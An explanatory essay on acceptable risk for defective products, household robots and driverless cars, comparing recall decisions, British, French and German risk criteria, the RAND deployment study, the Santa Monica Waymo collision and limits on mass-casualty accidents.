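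Part of the explanation is who bears the risk. A phone company loses customers if its phones burn them, but the farmers and children who find duds after a war had no say in the limit and gained nothing from the weapon's military value. More than 100 countries have concluded that no dud rate is low enough to justify this risk, and have joined a treaty that bans most cluster munitions.

### When removal is the greater danger

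With defibrillators, the patient bears the risk of both choices. In the Prizm 2 DR, damaged insulation could cause a short circuit when the device tried to deliver a shock. Guidant corrected the fault in 2002 but kept selling units from its old stock. It did not tell doctors in general until May 2005, after a 21-year-old student had died. Courthouse News reports that the company later paid $30 million to settle US claims that it had knowingly sold defective defibrillators.

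A patient who learns of such a fault can have the device replaced or leave it in. Let f be the chance that it fails when needed during its remaining life, d the chance that such a failure is fatal, and r the extra risk of death from replacing it now. Replacement is safer if

f × d > r.

The best-known evidence on r comes from Gould and Krahn's 2006 report on 2,915 Canadian patients whose defibrillators were under safety warnings. Doctors replaced the defibrillators of 533 patients. Complications led to another operation for 31 of them (5.8%), and two (about 0.4%) died after infections. Among all 2,915 patients, three devices failed because of the faults described in the warnings, and none of those failures caused harm.

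For 10,000 patients with a Prizm 2 DR, a future failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean ten failures and at most ten deaths. Replacing every device would cause about 38 deaths and 580 repeat operations. At the rate in the German case, four failures in 46,000 devices, leaving the devices in 10,000 patients would mean about one failure. The manufacturer in that case had recommended switching off a magnetic switch, which required no surgery. The European court left the German courts to decide whether that was enough, and the Federal Court of Justice sent the question back to the appeal court. A device can therefore be legally defective even though the patient is safer keeping it.

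The figures for the Prizm 2 DR are uncertain. Two deaths in 533 operations are consistent with a true risk of death anywhere from about 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 75. At the low end, replacement would be safer if most failures were fatal. The number of known failures is also a minimum, because doctors do not examine the implant of every patient who dies suddenly. If the real failure rate were four times higher than the known rate, replacing the device and leaving it in would be about equally dangerous.

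The answer also varies between patients with the same device. Someone who has already needed several shocks has a higher f than someone who received the implant as a precaution. For a patient whose battery will soon run out, r is close to zero because the operation is due anyway. A single decision about surgery for all 26,000 patients would have been wrong for many of them. Warning them would have let doctors check the devices more often or replace them early in the patients most likely to need a shock. Because a warning carries almost no physical risk, it can be justified at a far lower failure rate than surgery.

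### A robot that may strike someone

Suppose the manufacturer of the 100,000 household robots learns that one in 10,000 has a cracked brake that will let the arm swing into whoever is nearby. Ten robots are dangerous, and nobody knows which. There are three reasons for a low threshold: the blow could kill, it would come without warning, and it might hit a visiting child who gets no benefit from the robot. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission would regulate household robots, and under its rules even one defective product can be enough for a substantial hazard if the possible injury is serious.

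The cost of repair depends on how well the manufacturer can trace the faulty parts. If a technician's visit costs $200, checking every robot costs $20 million, or $2 million for each cracked brake. If records show that all the cracked brakes came from one delivery of 2,000, checking only the robots with those brakes costs $400,000, or $40,000 for each cracked brake. A manufacturer with good records can therefore justify a recall that would otherwise seem too expensive.

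Owners are also more likely to respond to a recall if the manufacturer pays for the repair. In Wheels, the D.C. Circuit cited a response rate of 75% for recalls in which the manufacturer paid, but only 7.6% in one case in which GM refused to. At those rates, two or three of the ten cracked brakes would stay in use if the repair were free, and nine would if owners had to pay. The manufacturer of a connected robot can do better by locking every arm remotely until a technician has checked it.

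Most owners could manage with a locked arm by washing their own dishes for a few weeks, but some may rely on the robot to help them out of bed. Each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a cracked brake. If going without the robot for a month gives one of these owners a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious fall, locking the arm is at least ten times as dangerous for that person as leaving it on. The manufacturer could visit these owners first and, until then, limit the arm's speed and the weight it lifts, much as doctors could switch off the magnetic switch without removing the defibrillator. Ten cracked brakes are enough to require an immediate warning and a check of every robot, but not to switch off every robot regardless of who depends on it.

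European owners whose robots had not hurt anyone probably could not claim compensation under the new directive, even if a court applied the pacemaker ruling to robots. The pacemaker patients needed surgery, which the court treated as a personal injury. Replacing a robot's brake injures nobody, and the directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself.

If the fault were in the software instead, a free update could reach all 100,000 robots without any visits. Because the repair would have so little downside, the manufacturer should act on the first confirmed case, or earlier if its engineers find the fault first. It would still need to test the update on a few robots, because a fix can fail, as it did when some of Samsung's replacement phones also caught fire.

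## Is a robot acceptable if it harms people less often than humans do?

There is a strong case for accepting a robot that harms people less often than humans do, but regulators can still find it unacceptable because they also consider who bears the remaining risk, whether the manufacturer could cheaply reduce it, and how many people one accident could kill. The answer also depends on which humans the robot is compared with, since a machine can be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one.

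### Three rules for one robot

Suppose the 100,000 household robots together kill one person a year, and two people live with each robot. Each resident then has a 1 in 200,000 chance of dying in a robot accident each year. British, French and German rules differ on whether that is tolerable.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have to bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". HSE considers risks above these limits unacceptable whatever their benefits, apart from exceptional cases, and risks below 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable. The household robots fall in the tolerable region between these levels, where the people responsible must make the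 risk as low as reasonably practicable.

HSE says that risks rarely reach the upper limits. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit for workers. A risk below one in a million can still cause concern. Gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain, but HSE took firm action because some landlords were putting tenants at risk by skipping cheap safety checks.

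The French rule, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"), requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. The robots pass if human helpers doing the same chores would accidentally kill two of the 200,000 residents a year, but fail if the residents used to do the chores themselves and nobody died. The rule therefore can't be applied until someone has chosen the old system to compare against, which is difficult for a robot that does a new combination of jobs.

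The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children of about ten. One technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that rate, since people live with several systems at once. Using recent death rates, Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, calculate a limit of about 1 in 400,000 a year (2.5 × 10^-6). The household robots exceed this limit, with twice the permitted risk. But they would meet the limit of about 1 in 100,000 that the European railway standard containing the rule derived from 1980s death rates. The limit becomes stricter as medicine and road safety save more children, even if the robots' risk stays the same.

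| Rule | Limit on the risk of death per year | Result for the household robots |
|---|---|---|
| British | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| French | The risk of the system that the robots replace | Depends on the system chosen |
| German | 1 in 400,000 on recent death rates | Fail |

An average over all residents can also hide a high risk to some of them. If the one death a year always occurs among the 2,000 residents whom robots lift out of bed, each of those 2,000 has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of dying that way. That is five times the British limit for the public, although the total number of deaths is the same.

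### What is reasonably practicable

The British duty to keep reducing a tolerable risk is often called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the test to a 1949 Court of Appeal decision, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The person responsible must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may refuse a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. ALARP can therefore require a measure that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject because its costs somewhat exceed its benefits.

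Suppose that the household robots last ten years, so they would kill ten people in that time. British government departments value the prevention of one death at roughly £2 million. The manufacturer is considering three invented improvements:

| Improvement | Cost for all robots | Deaths prevented | Value of the deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slipping clutch in the arm, £30 each | £3 million | 5 | £10 million |
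| Second camera, £200 each | £20 million | 3 | £6 million |
| Lighter arm, £1,000 each | £100 million | 1 | £2 million |

The clutch is worth its cost by any standard. The lighter arm costs 50 times its benefit, so the manufacturer could probably refuse it. The camera costs about three times its benefit, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but ALARP might still require it. HSE gives no formula for gross disproportion, but the larger the initial risk, the more the cost can exceed the benefit before the manufacturer may refuse a measure.

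A robot without the £30 clutch would fail this test even if it killed half as many people as human helpers do. For a safe robot, ALARP is therefore a stricter standard than a comparison with humans, as long as cheap improvements remain. HSE inspectors seldom do these calculations, because they can usually compare a machine with established good practice, but little exists for new technologies such as household humanoids. ALARP also does not guarantee that nobody will get hurt. HSE calls this an uncomfortable thought, but says that the only way to remove a risk entirely is to stop the activity.

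### The case for not waiting

The best-known argument for accepting imperfect machines comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, who modeled the introduction of driverless cars in the United States. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of all miles driven after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

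Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the short term in most of them. Early cars start replacing human drivers sooner, and they also improve faster because they drive more. In the early scenario, the cars are already 90% safer five years before the cautious regulators would allow the first sale. (RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was a co-founder of the robotics company Nuro and had worked on Google's driverless car, and says that this had no influence on the research.)

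The conclusion follows almost automatically if the cars are safer than people from the first day and never get worse. A regulator cannot be sure of either, since by Kalra's own earlier calculation even a 20% improvement would take billions of miles to show. Suppose that tests indicate a 10% improvement, but there is a one in five chance that they missed something and the car is 50% more dangerous. The expected number of deaths, compared with human driving, is

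0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.02,

so introducing the car would slightly increase deaths on average. If the tests had indicated a 30% improvement, the same doubt would leave an expected reduction of 14%. A regulator who asks for a margin may therefore care just as much about saving lives as one who does not.

Junietz and colleagues show that each new generation of airliners at first had a higher rate of fatal accidents than the existing ones, but after five to ten years had the lowest rate of all. They take this as a reason to introduce driverless cars and monitor them closely, since no test could have found every flaw in advance. But some passengers who bore the extra risk in the early years did not benefit from the later improvement.

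Kalra warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any delay would, and concluded that the right time to deploy is probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". China froze new robotaxi licenses after the Wuhan stoppage, even though police reported no injuries, which supports the concern about a backlash.

Developers have also taken an approach between the two RAND scenarios. Waymo ran its cars as a fleet in a few cities instead of selling them to the public. It gained 271 million driverless miles of experience while keeping the ability to repair or withdraw every car. This approach may save fewer lives than faster adoption would, but it limits the damage if the safety estimate is wrong.

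### New victims and unfamiliar failures

A fall in total deaths can hide a rise in deaths among one group. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine driverless cars that halve road deaths, but whose remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They also quote the transport researcher Noah Goodall, who suggested that a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, even though it saves 900 lives overall. Unlike the occupants, the pedestrians neither chose the car nor benefit from it.

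However, nearly every safety measure changes who dies. In the 1990s, airbags saved thousands of Americans but killed some children in front seats. Regulators kept the airbags but changed the rules so that the bags would inflate less forcefully. The same approach suits robots. If a robot's victims follow a pattern that the manufacturer can correct at a reasonable cost, the manufacturer should correct it even if the robot's overall safety record is good.

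Waymo's data show no such shift for pedestrians as a whole. The company reports 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected for human drivers over the same distance. But seven crashes are too few to show whether smaller groups, such as children near school buses, road workers or people in wheelchairs, face a higher risk than before.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes to protect individuals directly.

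The 2022 paper sets a maximum acceptable risk that a car may impose on anyone with a single maneuver. The car may exceed this maximum only if it has no other option. Speed limits already allow some risk in exchange for faster traffic, though nobody states how much.

A machine can also fail in a way that a person would not. In San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi ran over someone and then pulled over with the victim still under the car, which a human driver would be unlikely to do. Koopman and Widen argue that a driving computer should meet the same standard of care as a person, whatever its average record. A human driver who runs a stop sign and kills a pedestrian is still to blame, even after twenty years without a crash.

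Some failures that seem unique to machines are partly caused by human error. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles, presumably driven by humans, also passed the bus during that stop.

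### Which human driver?

Crash statistics for the average driver include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose a tenth of drivers are like this and crash ten times per million miles, while the rest crash once. If they all drive the same distance, the average is 1.9 crashes per million miles. A robot that crashes 1.5 times per million miles would crash 21% less often than the average, but 50% more often than most drivers.

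Rules differ on whether automated vehicles should be compared with average human drivers or careful ones. A German government ethics commission said in 2017 that driverless cars must promise at least "a diminution in harm compared with human driving", a principle known as a positive risk balance. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is stricter, requiring the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* that UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, makes the comparison with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

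A careful driver is a fairer standard for a machine that never drinks, but harder to measure. Police records can show which crashes involved alcohol, but nobody knows exactly how many miles people drive sober and alert. The UN regulation avoids this problem for certain situations by defining the driver numerically. When another car cuts in, its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. This gives a clear test for that maneuver, but it doesn't show how often such a driver would crash in a year.

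The comparison also depends on the car and the road. According to Koopman and Widen, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road as on its safest. They warn of a "risk subsidy", in which a new car's automatic emergency braking hides the faults of its driving software. They cite an analysis that found about 11% more crashes with an automation feature switched on than with it off. A fair test of the software would compare it with a person driving the same car on the same roads.

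Waymo's public crash comparison uses the average driver, but its researchers have also built a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In 2022, they tested the model and Waymo's software on reconstructions of 16 fatal crashes in Arizona, putting each in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 10 of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 12. Matching this model is much harder than matching the average driver, but the model mainly represents how quickly someone responds to a danger. A careful driver may also slow down before any danger appears.

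### The collision in Santa Monica

A Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. According to NHTSA's first account, reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

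A simple calculation shows what this claim requires. Suppose that every driver brakes at 7.6 meters per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, and that the child appears at the same distance each time. Taking Waymo's impact speed as 6 mph gives these results:

| Driver | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Waymo's car | 6 mph |
| Same approach speed, brakes 0.1 seconds later | 10 mph |
| Same approach speed, brakes 0.28 seconds later | 14 mph |
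| Same approach speed, brakes 0.44 seconds later or more | 17 mph |
| Approaches at 12 mph, brakes 0.28 seconds later | No collision |

Waymo's figure of 14 mph is plausible, since it implies that a person would start to brake only about a quarter of a second after the car did. An impact at that speed would have had more than five times as much energy as the actual one. But a driver who reacted that much later would still have stopped in time if they had approached at 12 mph. Waymo compares the car with a person who drove up to the school at the same speed. Reaction times don't show whether a careful and competent driver would have gone more slowly past children and double-parked cars.

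NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations. According to Land Line's report on the NTSB's preliminary findings, the child got out of the last of five cars queuing at an intersection and crossed quickly between her car and the one ahead. The findings confirm that the Waymo was traveling at 17 mph. She fell, walked to the curb and reported minor injuries that did not require a hospital visit. The NTSB was still investigating in March 2026. Land Line's account includes no official estimate of how a human driver would have done, so that comparison still comes only from Waymo.

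### How much safer people want machines to be

Surveys suggest that most people want more than a small improvement over humans. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving cars. Comparing the risk levels that equal shares of respondents accepted, they found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerated. For half of the respondents to find the risk broadly acceptable, it had to be about a hundred times lower than current traffic risk.

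Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) looked for the causes of such demands in three studies with 4,566 participants. They found that people are biased against decisions by algorithms and also overrate their own driving, so a car that is merely safer than average seems less safe to them than driving themselves. Attempts to correct these biases had little success. In three more recent experiments, Julian De Freitas and colleagues described crashes in which another driver was at fault. Participants held the maker of a self-driving car more liable than a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car, partly because they could more easily imagine what the self-driving car might have done differently.

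Some of this is clearly bias, but people who think they are safer than average can be right. In the example with 1.9 crashes per million miles, nine out of ten drivers are safer than average, because a few bad drivers account for more than half of the crashes. If one of the safer drivers switched to the robot that crashes 1.5 times per million miles, their risk would rise by half.

People also accept much less risk when they have no choice. Junietz and colleagues report that people accept a risk of death of about 1 in 100,000 a year at work, and almost any risk in activities they choose for pleasure. They accept only about a tenth of the workplace risk from dangers they cannot control, such as train crashes, and about a hundredth from major technologies such as nuclear power. A robotaxi can also harm children on the sidewalk, who did not choose the risk as its passengers did.

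Demanding that driverless cars be four or five times as safe as human drivers is also a reasonable response to weak evidence. If a company's safety estimate could be wrong by a factor of four, a car that seems five times as safe as a human driver is still safer even if the estimate is off by that much. On city streets, Waymo's rate of injury crashes is less than a fifth of the human benchmark, which roughly meets this demand. In the guidance on the EU rules, Ciuffo and colleagues allow manufacturers to consider the public's low tolerance of driverless crashes when they set their targets.

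A hundredfold improvement is much harder to justify as a condition for letting cars onto the road. Even a car that never made a mistake could not stop human drivers from rear-ending it, as they often do with Waymo's cars. Survey respondents also lose nothing by demanding such an improvement, whereas a real delay leaves people dependent on human drivers for longer.

### One hundred deaths at once

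The limits for individuals do not distinguish between a hundred accidents that kill one person each and one accident that kills a hundred. Regulators therefore also measure group risk with an F-N curve, which plots how often accidents kill N or more people (F) against N. Sykora (2018) explains that group risk usually determines how safe a railway structure must be, because each person spends so little time there that individual risk is small. The same could be true of a robot that thousands of people pass briefly in a station.

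HSE considers it intolerable if a major industrial site has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. It based this figure on the risk that ministers had judged just tolerable around the chemical plants on Canvey Island in the Thames. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, that one point gives a whole line. The Netherlands has used a steeper one, in which ten times as many deaths call for a frequency a hundred times lower:

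| Deaths in one accident | British limit per year, in proportion | Dutch guideline per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Suppose the household robots have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a bad software update that kills 100 people. Each resident's risk from the update is 1 in 2 million a year, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. But the accident is ten times as likely as the British line allows and 10,000 times as likely as the Dutch one does. HSE wrote its criterion for single industrial sites, so it would not automatically apply to robots in 100,000 homes, but there is a reason to apply something like it, because one update can reach all the robots.

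People disagree about whether a large accident deserves extra weight. Opponents point out that each victim loses just as much, however many others die the same day. Suppose £20 million could prevent either one death in a mass accident or ten deaths in separate accidents. A regulator who counts each death in a mass accident as ten would value the two options equally, and could let nine more people die.

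Those who favor giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once argue that such accidents do harm beyond the deaths. They can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a whole community and convince the public that nobody understands the technology. Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that the number of deaths is a poor measure of this wider harm. An accident that kills few people can have enormous effects if it reveals a danger nobody had recognized, as Three Mile Island did. They thought a regulator should estimate these effects directly instead of multiplying the deaths by a fixed factor.

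Avoiding large accidents can also conflict with fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Suppose a danger is certain to kill one particular person in a group of a hundred. Most people would think it fairer to give each of the hundred an independent 1% chance of dying. On average one person would still die, but the chance of two or more deaths rises from zero to 26%. Anyone who prefers the fairer arrangement is accepting some risk of a larger accident.

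For the most severe failures, the permitted probabilities become too small to verify. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* starts from a British rule for nuclear waste, which treats a risk of killing about five people as unacceptable if it exceeds one in a million a year. Scaled in proportion to the world's population, the limit for killing everyone is about 10^-15 a year, and any extra aversion to large accidents lowers it further. No test or calculation could show that a robot fleet meets that limit. A manufacturer can more easily limit how many people one failure could kill, for example by never updating more than 1,000 robots on the same day.
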